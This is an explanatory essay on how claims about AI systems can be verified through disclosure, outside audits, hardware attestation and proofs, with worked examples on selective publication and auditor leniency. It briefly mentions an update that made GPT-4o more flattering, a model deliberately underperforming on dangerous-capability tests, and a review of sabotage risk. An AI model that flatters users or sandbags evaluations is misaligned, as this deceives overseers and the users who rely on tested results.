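# Disclosure, attestation and proof: three ways to verify claims about AI systems

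## What it means to verify a claim about an AI system

AI developers make claims about their models and their own behaviour. They may say that a model refuses to help build weapons, that an independent group tested it before release, or that customers' data stays private. Other people act on these claims, but few can check them, because most commercial models run on machines the developer controls and customers see only the text that comes back. Verification is the attempt to give customers, regulators or rival companies evidence they can check.

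*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) gave the account that most later work starts from. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. A statement is falsifiable if some possible finding would count against it. The paper takes its structure from safety engineering, where nuclear and aviation engineers separate the claim (the model is safe to release), the evidence (test results, design documents, past experience) and the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The argument is easy to leave out, but a test score is only evidence, and somebody still has to explain why the score shows that the model is safe.

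This sense of "verify" is looser than in formal verification, where the goal is a mathematical proof. Brundage and colleagues had in mind claims that evidence can show to be likely or unlikely but seldom settles. They also listed six typical developer claims, five of which begin with "We will". The broadest, that the developer will act in line with society's interests, is so vague that it is hard to name a finding that would refute it.

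The claimant makes a claim and the relying party acts on it. Often a separate verifier examines the evidence. These terms come from computer security. *RFC 9334*, an internet architecture document on remote attestation (a signed report from hardware listing the software it has loaded), distinguishes the verifier, which appraises the evidence against a policy, from the relying party, which uses the result. For example, a bank's server might refuse to deal with any machine that the verifier has not cleared. One party can fill both roles. When the roles are separate, the relying party also depends on the verifier to be competent and honest.

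A verification claim is a statement about an AI system or its developer, offered together with a way for others to check it. *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, uses a similar definition that includes a verification mechanism. Published claims often lack one. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 model developers and found that an outsider could check 21% of them using only what the developers had released alongside them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test protocols and missing access to the evaluation context. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from model documentation and benchmark reports and found 38.1% of them well supported. Safety claims had the lowest share, at 26.3%. The two studies used different scales and samples, so their percentages are not comparable, but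 both found that most claims fell short.

### Weights, hashes and signatures

Model weights are "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behavior", according to *Beyond the binary*, a paper on open models by the think tank CFG. Training sets these numbers, and they usually stay fixed after release. Inference is the computation that produces an answer from the weights and a user's input.

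The weights are only part of the AI system a customer uses. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) limits the model to its parameters, which excludes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, count retrieval of outside documents, misuse filters, inference settings, and serving software and hardware as further parts of a hosted system. Changing any of these can change the system's answers even if the weights stay the same.

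A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, says that an approved function should make it infeasible to find an input that yields a chosen output, or two different inputs that yield the same output. If two parties compute the same hash, they can therefore assume they hold the same file. But a host that stores the same weights at lower numerical precision to save memory has a different file with a different hash, even if the model's answers barely differ.

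A hash commitment is a published hash that commits a developer to a specific file without revealing the file. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its model's weights in March and keeps the weights secret. If it gives an inspector a file in June, the inspector can recompute the hash to check whether the file is the same one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this idea to a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. The agency signs a list of hashes covering the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and stores it in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. The agency then cannot redefine the approved configuration later. A hash alone hides a file only if outsiders cannot guess the file's contents. They cannot guess a model's weights, but they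 may be able to identify a short system prompt by hashing a list of likely prompts and looking for a match. The usual remedy is to mix random data into the file before hashing it.

A digital signature ties a file or statement to the holder of a private key. The holder signs with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NIST's *Digital Signatures* page describes a signature as assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which makes it harder for the signer to disown the statement later.

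Developers can already sign models this way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file in a model's package by its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. Someone who downloads the package can confirm who published it and that it arrived intact. The signature does not show whether the model is any good, and a false safety report can also carry a valid signature.

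### One sentence, three claims

Suppose a developer tells its users: "The model answering you is the one the outside evaluator tested, and it passed." The sentence sounds like a single assurance. It contains three claims:

- Identity: the weights that the evaluator tested produced this answer.
- Event: the evaluator ran a particular test on those weights and got a particular result.
- Property: the model is safe in the respect that the test covers.

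Ristea and Mavroudis similarly divide any statement that a system has some property into two parts. The substantive part is that somebody evaluated some configuration and it showed the property. The referential part, which is the identity claim, is that you are now using that configuration. Splitting the substantive part again is useful because an honest evaluator can run a test, report a pass, and still be wrong about safety if the test was too easy.

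In practice, customers cannot check a model's identity, even though identity looks like the simplest of the three claims to verify. In April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model kept the same name throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. They also examined the most detailed identifier they could find, a field that one of OpenAI's interfaces returns with each answer to mark the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 answers across six model names, keeping the request and its settings fixed for each name. The most consistent name, a dated snapshot, still returned 37 different values, and the most common value appeared in only 18.8% of answers. This doesn't prove that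 OpenAI swapped models, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field covers, and a change of hardware might alter it while the weights stay the same. But it does show that customers cannot use the field to find out whether the model has changed.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for any public means of closing this gap at nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and not for every result. None gave outsiders a way to match an answer to the evaluated version. A single rater scored the companies, though a co-author then audited the evidence. They did find one hosting company, Replicate, that labels each version of a model with a hash, and they take this as a sign that the obstacle is not technical. That conclusion may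 be a little hasty, because the hash identifies the version Replicate names, but a remote customer still has to trust Replicate that the named version ran.

The event claim should say more than "it passed". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on measuring such systems, says a result is "best read as a sentence, not a scalar", because it belongs to one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), one workload, one software version and one hardware setup. A full event claim might state that on a given date the evaluator put a specified set of 500 harmful requests to the weights with a given hash, under a given system prompt, and that the model refused 480 of them, where 475 counted as a pass. The hash can then link the event to the model's identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes making this link with isolated hardware that hashes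 the weights during training, evaluation and deployment so that a verifier can compare the values. It judged the technique close to ready for production in 2025, but left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

The property claim covers more than the event. The five hundred requests are a sample, and users will send others, in other languages and with more persistence. A hash cannot show that the sample represents the rest, so somebody has to argue that it does.

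### What the claim is about

The forms of verification open to a claim depend on its object.

A file is the easiest. Anyone who holds the weights can compute their hash and compare it with the published one.

A computation is harder to verify because it is over in a moment and usually happens on someone else's machine. The identity claim is about a computation, since the developer may have the right file on disk but use a cheaper model to answer. A verifier with access to the weights and close control of the settings can rerun the computation. Without that access, the verifier needs hardware that reports what it loaded or a cryptographic proof that the stated weights produced the stated output.

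A model's behaviour includes what it would do on inputs nobody has tried. Tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. A formal proof could in principle cover them all, but only against a specification, an exact written statement of the property to be proved, and "refuses harmful requests" is far too vague to be one. A narrower claim, such as "the model refused 480 of these 500 requests", describes a specific computation that a verifier can check. But it doesn't cover the other requests, which the relying party wanted to know about.

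Claims about the organisation's conduct describe what people did or did not do, such as "we gave the evaluator full access" or "nobody trained the model on the test questions". Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a log since it was signed, but not that the staff wrote everything down. To verify conduct, the relying party depends on what the developer publishes and on outsiders who can read records and question employees. The event claim is also partly about conduct, since an evaluator might run a test five times and report only the best score.

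A claim about a future act, such as a statement that the developer will pause training if a model crosses some threshold, cannot be checked against a record of the act because none exists yet. Whether the statement amounts to a promise is a separate question. A verifier can still examine the developer's present situation. Brundage and colleagues note that incentives are evidence about future behaviour, so a legally binding obligation or a penalty for breach makes such a claim more credible, though neither makes it true.

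### Whom or what must the relying party still trust?

Disclosure, attestation and proof are best told apart by the answer to that question.

With disclosure, the claimant publishes information about itself or its system, and the relying party trusts that the information is accurate, complete and current. Disclosure alone can be weak evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates developers' self-reported evaluations as giving "very little confidence". Disclosure is stronger when it includes what readers need to repeat the work. For example, a reader who can download both the weights and the test does not have to take the reported score on trust.

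Attestation supports a claim with evidence or a judgment from a source other than the claimant. In third-party attestation, an outside person or organization examines the evidence and states a conclusion under its own name, so trust shifts from the claimant to the examiner's competence, independence and access. In remote attestation, the evidence comes from hardware, typically a trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner. Anyone relying on the attestation must then trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

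With proof, the relying party does not need to believe the prover. A cryptographic proof is data that lets a checker confirm that a stated computation was done correctly, with a bounded chance of error (its soundness). A formal proof is a mathematical derivation showing that a described system meets a written specification. The relying party must still trust the mathematics and the checking software, and trust that the statement proved matches the one it cares about. These are trust assumptions, meaning conditions that the check does not test but that must hold for the claim to follow.

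Brundage and colleagues sorted their mechanisms differently, into institutional, software and hardware ones. Their grouping is useful for deciding what to build, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to believe a claim, because it separates auditors from secure chips even though the relying party has to trust either one to vouch for the claim.

### Verified, true, safe, trustworthy

A claim can be true even if nobody can verify it. For example, all nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample may be serving exactly the models they evaluated. A false claim can also pass verification if one of the trust assumptions fails.

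Verification also differs from evaluation, which finds out how a model behaves. Verification checks whether a claim holds up, and a claim about an evaluation can be verified even if the evaluation itself was poor. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, says that independent evaluation has to come before certification, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. NTIA also wants developers to keep backing their claims throughout a system's life, and cites a comment from the advocacy group CDT that audits before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings.

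Trustworthiness is a property of the developer and builds up over many claims. Brundage and colleagues call an actor trustworthy if it routinely provides sufficient evidence for what it says, but they note that a developer's values and the recourse it offers to people its systems harm also matter. A company could provide evidence for every statement it makes and still not disclose what its users most need to know. They add that some important claims can't be verified, which is one reason they want governments and standards bodies to work on developers' incentives as well.

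## Disclosure: what publishing information establishes

AI developers disclose information about themselves and their systems mostly in model cards and system cards. A model card describes how the developer built a model, which uses it suits and how it scored on tests. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A system card is usually longer and covers a whole product, including its safeguards and the dangerous abilities the developer tested for. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It argues that such documents have become part of how developers answer to the public for their models, even when developers don't publish the most decisive evidence.

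Some claims in these documents, such as "We tested the model extensively before release", rest only on the developer's word. Other disclosures include what a reader needs to rerun a test, such as the weights, the questions and the settings. Even a completely accurate disclosure can mislead, because the developer chooses what to publish.

Selective publication is hard to detect. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of passing a safety test on each run. If the runs are independent, a developer that tries five times has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), and it can publish only a passing run. A reader who checks the published run, even from the raw transcripts, will find nothing wrong with it.

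### Cheap talk and unravelling

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much the receiver can learn from such a message depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree. In their worked example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to act as if it were somewhat higher. If the sender wants it 0.05 higher, the receiver can learn at most which of three ranges the number falls in. If the sender wants it 0.25 or more higher, the receiver learns nothing. Likewise, customers learn nothing from a developer's claim that its model is safe if the developer would say so whether or not it was true. Cheap talk is more informative when interests coincide. For example, a developer gains little by misleading customers about which languages its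 model handles well if disappointed customers soon leave.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever the seller publishes. In that setting, buyers can also learn from the seller's silence.

Suppose a model's safety has one of ten levels, from 1 to 10, all equally likely. Only the developer knows the level, and customers pay a price equal to the level they expect. If every developer is silent, customers expect the average, 5.5, so a developer at level 6 or above earns more by publishing proof of its level. Once those developers publish, customers know that a silent developer is between 1 and 5, and they expect 3. Developers at levels 4 and 5 now gain by publishing, which lowers the expectation again. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when every developer above level 1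 has published and customers know that a silent developer is at level 1.

This result needs disclosure to be free. If publishing costs the developer 2.25, in the same units as the price, the process stops early:

| Step | Silent levels, no cost | Customers expect | Silent levels, cost of 2.25 | Customers expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 1 to 7 | 4 |
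| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 to 6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 |

A developer at level 5 would keep 2.75 after paying to publish, and it gets 3 by staying silent. So levels 1 to 5 all stay silent, and customers pay the same price for each. (A second outcome is also stable. If customers expect level 5 to publish, they value silence at only 2.5, and level 5 then does better by publishing.)

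Disclosure takes staff time and can expose AI developers to lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) notes that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they limit outsiders' access. Security is sometimes a good reason, since some details would help an attacker. Legal costs can also be large. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that complies fully may be supplying evidence for a copyright suit against itself. It could rationally prefer the smaller penalty for not disclosing.

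Unravelling depends on more than the cost of disclosure. Readers must be able to check what a developer publishes, know that it has something to withhold, and notice when it stays silent. Developers must also stand to lose by lying, or their disclosures become cheap talk.

### How much can readers check?

Chaudhury and Mahule each tried to measure this with an audit, in papers for 2026 workshops at ICML, a machine learning conference. Chaudhury drew the 61 claims from 16 public documents and scored each on a custom six-field rubric. About 13 claims (21%) passed.

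Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford. The three-point scale followed guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, which leaves about 42% in between. Among safety claims, slightly more were unsubstantiated (28.1%) than well supported.

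These percentages depend on how strictly each author judged the claims. A rubric that requires the exact test prompts will pass fewer claims than one that accepts a description of the test. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the main figure, obtained by repeatedly resampling the claims. That accounts for chance in the sampling, but a second rater with a different standard for "well supported" could get a figure outside it. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and it covers only 61 claims. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share the same faults, which widens the range further. Mahule's sample includes Hugging Face model cards, which anyone can post, and HELM reports, which Stanford researchers produce, so the result is not a measure of the leading companies. The two audits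 support the conclusion that many published claims lack adequate backing, but not a ranking of developers or a trend over time.

Audits of this kind are disclosures too, and readers need to be able to check them. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits that alter a benchmark's questions to see whether it measures what it should. They argue that an audit's conclusion can result from implementation details that the reported numbers don't show. When they applied a six-point check to their own audit, which covered only two models and five benchmarks, none of its results counted as confirmed.

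*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that it can also be hard to decide what counts as a claim. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, and publishers often claim that the small version matches the original. The paper compares six model cards from one publisher with the same underlying evidence. Three claimed equivalence in words, two put the two models' scores side by side without comment, and one had only a table cell. An auditor who counted only sentences would miss the last three. A reader may draw the same conclusion from two adjacent scores as from a sentence, but a publisher that gives only the scores has made no statement that anyone could hold it to. No second person checked this classification, but the paper comes with the archived sources and their hashes, so a reader can redo it.

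A simpler measure is whether a published score comes with the settings needed to repeat the test. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of reported results, finds that 78% of results leave out at least one of these settings. Those most often missing are for output length (77%) and decoding (76%), the rules by which the model picks each next word. A developer could publish these routine details in one line, and trade secrecy seems a poor explanation for leaving them out.

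Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* warns that even a test anyone can repeat may not support the claim built on it. A developer might publish everything needed to reproduce its model's score on a medical exam and then claim that the model can safely advise patients. A reader could confirm the score and still reject the claim about safety.

### Do readers notice what is missing?

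Unravelling assumes that customers know the developer has something to publish, and often they don't. One example is train-test overlap, the extent to which a model's training data contain the test questions. A high score means much less if the model was trained on the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of 13 companies disclosed this overlap adequately. A reader can't tell whether a given company measured it and disliked the result or never measured it. Companies with bad results can therefore stay silent without giving them away, and every company has a reason not to measure.

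The Foundation Model Transparency Index addresses companies' silence by putting the same 100 questions to each of them and publishing who answered. Its third edition, published in December 2025, was still the latest when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in October 2026 in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*. Two team members independently scored each company on each question, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could contest their scores before publication. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

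The 2024 average was 58, but part of the fall comes from changes in the indicators and the sample. Only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged, 55 were new, and the team had made several of the others stricter. In 2024 the Index relied on reports that companies had agreed to submit, while in 2025 the team wrote the initial reports itself for six companies that submitted nothing. Without the four companies that the Index had never scored before, the 2025 average rises to about 49, which removes roughly half of the drop. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

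The ranking doesn't look much like unravelling. In theory, the best developers publish and the others have to follow. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are clustered in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little to gain from a very good one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask for documentation and notice when it is missing, as unravelling requires. However, this is a handful of companies, and Amazon, which the Index also classes as focused on business customers, is not among the leaders.

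Companies seem to face few consequences for staying out of the Index. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and have no score. One company said its team was too busy.

A high score also does not show that a company's answers are true. The Index gives a point for publishing the relevant information, and the team cannot inspect a company's training data to check its description. Readers also cannot judge a company's redactions unless an outsider who has seen the full text vouches for them.

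### When the law requires disclosure

When information isn't disclosed voluntarily, governments can make disclosure compulsory. Shen and colleagues examined laws on training data and identified three gaps between what policymakers want from disclosure and what they get. They call the corresponding mistakes fallacies.

The specification gap arises when the information a law requires cannot serve the law's purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data include personal information. If the answer is yes, a woman still cannot tell whether a model learned from her medical blog. She would need to submit the blog and get an answer about that text. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and they found no current policy that mandates it. An auditor also cannot tell from a summary of sources whether a dataset represents the population, and would need a large random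 sample or the whole dataset.

The enforcement gap is about whether companies comply and whether what they publish is true. Shen and colleagues argue that the history of the nutrition label, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model, is a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 may fare no better, because it assigns no agency to enforce it and the likely penalty, under a general state law on unfair competition, is at most $2,500 per violation. By contrast, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules. California's SB 53, a later law on the largest developers, also forbids materially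 false statements about catastrophic risk.

Even a well-funded agency would find omissions from a disclosure much harder to detect than false claims in it. Given a list of training data, an investigator can test whether the model behaves as if it had seen the listed items. To find items the developer left off, the investigator has to guess what to test for.

The impact gap remains even when disclosures are useful and accurate. People may not understand them. US home loans come with some 50 disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. Customers may also have no alternative if every good model was built the same way. Companies can also comply in form only. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out. An AI developer could likewise list thousands of data sources in no useful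 order. Shen and colleagues would rather aim disclosures at journalists, academics and nonprofits, who have the time and skill to interpret them for everyone else.

These points about training data apply only partly to claims about safety tests. Anyone with access to a model can question it and compare its answers with what the developer reported, which isn't possible with a secret dataset. The specification gap applies most directly, because even if a law required every developer to publish its safety test results, each could comply by publishing results from a test so easy that any model would pass.

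### Publishing invites contradiction

Disclosure can have value even if nobody checks it right away. A published claim stays on the record, and people can test it years later with tools that did not exist when the developer wrote it.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, to re-examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. These figures need some caution because separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers and missing materials held up work on others. Still, the event shows how easy checking can become once researchers publish their methods, though a system card usually gives checkers far less to work with than a paper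 does.

Rivals also have a motive to check. Shen and colleagues cite the juice maker POM Wonderful, which sued Coca-Cola over how it advertised a pomegranate drink while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims. An AI company might have similar reasons to test a competitor's safety results, and would have the staff to do it.

A disclosure is more credible when others could show it to be false. If a developer reports 480 refusals on 500 listed requests, critics can rerun the test. Publishing a false figure is therefore riskier than publishing nothing, so the precision is modest evidence that the developer believes the number. "Our model has robust safeguards" carries no such risk. But a developer worried about being contradicted also has a motive to be vague, and ambiguous wording was one of the main failures in Chaudhury's audit. The risk of contradiction discourages disclosure,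 just as the cost of 2.25 does in the example above, and it is greatest for developers that have something to hide or are unsure of their own results.

Attestation and proof also depend on published information. A chip can report the hash of the weights it has loaded, but the hash is useful only to someone who knows which hash belongs to the tested model. A proof that a system meets a specification is no use to a reader who hasn't seen the specification.

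### What disclosure does for "the one the outside evaluator tested"

On its own, the developer's claim that "The model answering you is the one the outside evaluator tested, and it passed" is an assertion without evidence. How much evidence disclosure can add depends first on whether the developer releases the weights.

If the developer publishes the model's weights, a user can download them, compare their hash with the one in the evaluator's report, and run the model on her own machine. She then knows which weights she is using because she loaded them herself. She can also rerun the test if the developer or evaluator has published it.

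A customer of a hosted model is in a much weaker position, because she has no file to compare with a published hash of the tested weights. Several of the Index's indicators bear on the identity claim. They cover whether a company discloses its protocol for naming versions, a log of changes, the default system prompt and the numerical precision at which it serves the model. A developer that published all four would have made a detailed statement that a former employee or a later investigator could contradict. But the customer would still rely on the developer's account of what runs on its own servers.

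Disclosure does more for the event claim, because a second party was present at the test. The developer can name the evaluator and publish the date, the number of runs and the results, and readers can ask the evaluator to confirm the account. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods, although some evaluators publish their own accounts. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had.

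The developer and evaluator could guard against selective publication by publishing the list of planned tests, and the number of runs for each, before testing begins. If the list has six tests and the system card reports five, anyone can see that a result is missing. This restores one of the conditions for unravelling, since readers know what the developer is withholding. Publishing the list works only if the evaluator runs no unannounced trials beforehand.

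Publishing the test itself helps most with checking the property claim, that the model is safe in the respect tested. Outsiders can then see, for example, that all 500 requests were in English or that none came from a persistent user. But published requests can end up in the training data of later models, which may learn to refuse those 500 and little else. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a hash commitment to the requests when it runs the test and releasing the requests once it has stopped using them.

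## Third-party attestation: what an outside examiner adds

A customer who cannot inspect a developer's systems can rely on an outside examiner who has inspected them. Accountants, testing laboratories and factory inspectors have long done this kind of work, and their standards make distinctions that people in AI often blur.

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for checking products and organizations against stated requirements, classifies attestations by who makes them. In first-party attestation, the supplier vouches for its own product. In second-party attestation, a customer checks the product, as when a hospital tests a model before buying it. In third-party attestation, the examiner is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. Under this scheme, a system card is a first-party attestation even when it reports an outsider's results, because the developer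 wrote it and chose what to include. The outsider's own published report is a third-party attestation.

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements, distinguishes two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the examiner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively, for example that in its opinion the company followed its release procedure. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work and states only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the company broke the procedure. This conclusion is much weaker, because an examiner who looks at little evidence is likely to miss problems. Reports on AI systems can use the weaker form without labeling it as limited assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives an example in which an evaluator, after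 three weeks of sending requests to a system, "found no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

The examiner's main advantage over the public is access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Access is of little use without the skill to interpret the information. For example, a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and most customers could not recognise this even with every transcript.

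An examiner also risks its reputation if it issues a false report under its own name. That risk discourages false reports but does not always prevent them. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of its client Enron despite this risk, and collapsed in 2002 after Enron failed. A customer who relies on an attestation still has to decide how far to trust the attester.

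### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer's claim is true, and that an honest auditor passes 95% of true claims and mistakenly passes 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 600 are true and 570 of those pass, while 400 are false and 40 of those pass. So 570 of the 610 passes belong to true claims, and a pass should raise the customer's belief from 60% to 93%.

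Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the auditor passes everything. On average, 579 of the true claims and 148 of the false ones would then pass, so a pass should raise the customer's confidence in a claim only to 80%.

| Auditor | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 10% | 93% |
| 10% chance of passing everything | 95.5% | 19% | 88% |
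| 30% chance of passing everything | 96.5% | 37% | 80% |
| 30% chance of passing everything, otherwise never wrong | 100% | 30% | 83% |

In the last row, the auditor never makes an honest mistake, yet a pass raises the customer's confidence in the claim to only 83%. Cutting the chance of a rubber stamp from 30% to 10% raises confidence more, even with no improvement in the test.

A failed audit is just as informative when the auditor might be a rubber stamp. A rubber-stamp auditor passes everything, so a fail must have come from an honest audit. After a fail, the customer's belief should drop to about 8% whether the chance of a rubber stamp was 30% or zero. Criticism from an evaluator with close ties to a developer therefore deserves more weight than its praise.

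A second auditor helps if its honesty does not depend on the first one's. The second pass then raises the customer's confidence in the claim from 80% to 91%. But if the developer picks both auditors for leniency, they will tend to be lenient together. In the extreme case, where either both auditors pass everything or neither does, the second pass raises confidence only to 82%.

### What makes an auditor lenient?

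The 30% figure is invented, but economists have tested how incentives affect what auditors report in another industry. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues published a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the plants then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from changing how the auditors were paid.

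Payment matters less for METR, the best-known evaluator of advanced AI. The nonprofit, which studies whether developers could lose control of their systems, is funded by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a large amount of free model access from these companies. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could probably keep operating after a dispute with any one developer.

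An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to do later evaluations, and it might lose that access if it writes a harsh report. The developer also has a reason to stay on good terms with the evaluator, because the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A developer that fell out with METR would have trouble finding a replacement that outsiders respected as much.

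Developers also control what an evaluator sees. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it gave the company a checklist to confirm assumptions the review was likely to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers had to take Anthropic's word for some of the review's assumptions without seeing exactly what Anthropic had said.

Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access to secrets, since that access makes an evaluator a target for thieves. METR's list of updates records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case.

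A developer that controls publication can mislead customers even when every auditor is honest. Suppose it hires three of the honest auditors in the example and publishes only a passing result. If their errors are independent, a false claim has a 27% chance of earning at least one pass, up from 10% with one auditor. A customer who sees a single published pass should be 85% confident in the claim, but she would be 93% confident if she did not know about the other two audits. A contract can guard against this by letting the auditor publish whatever it finds, or at least announce that an audit took place.

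*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safeguards against such pressures, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

### Four levels of assurance

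Two evaluators can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit could have found:

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out |
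| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some view of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results; policies that staff ignore | Secret training runs; long-running concealment; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
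| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppy work but has to assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is meant to catch most deception. According to the paper, though, a very suspicious party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and AAL-4 is designed with agreements between the United States and China in mind.

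The levels also differ in whether they can support the identity claim, which is that the model answering a customer is the one the evaluator tested. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for this. At AAL-2 the auditor checks whether the two models match by comparing statistical patterns in their behaviour. This would address the gap Abraham and Bucknall found, but only while the auditor keeps checking. The paper recommends that audit conclusions should list the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse when those conditions change.

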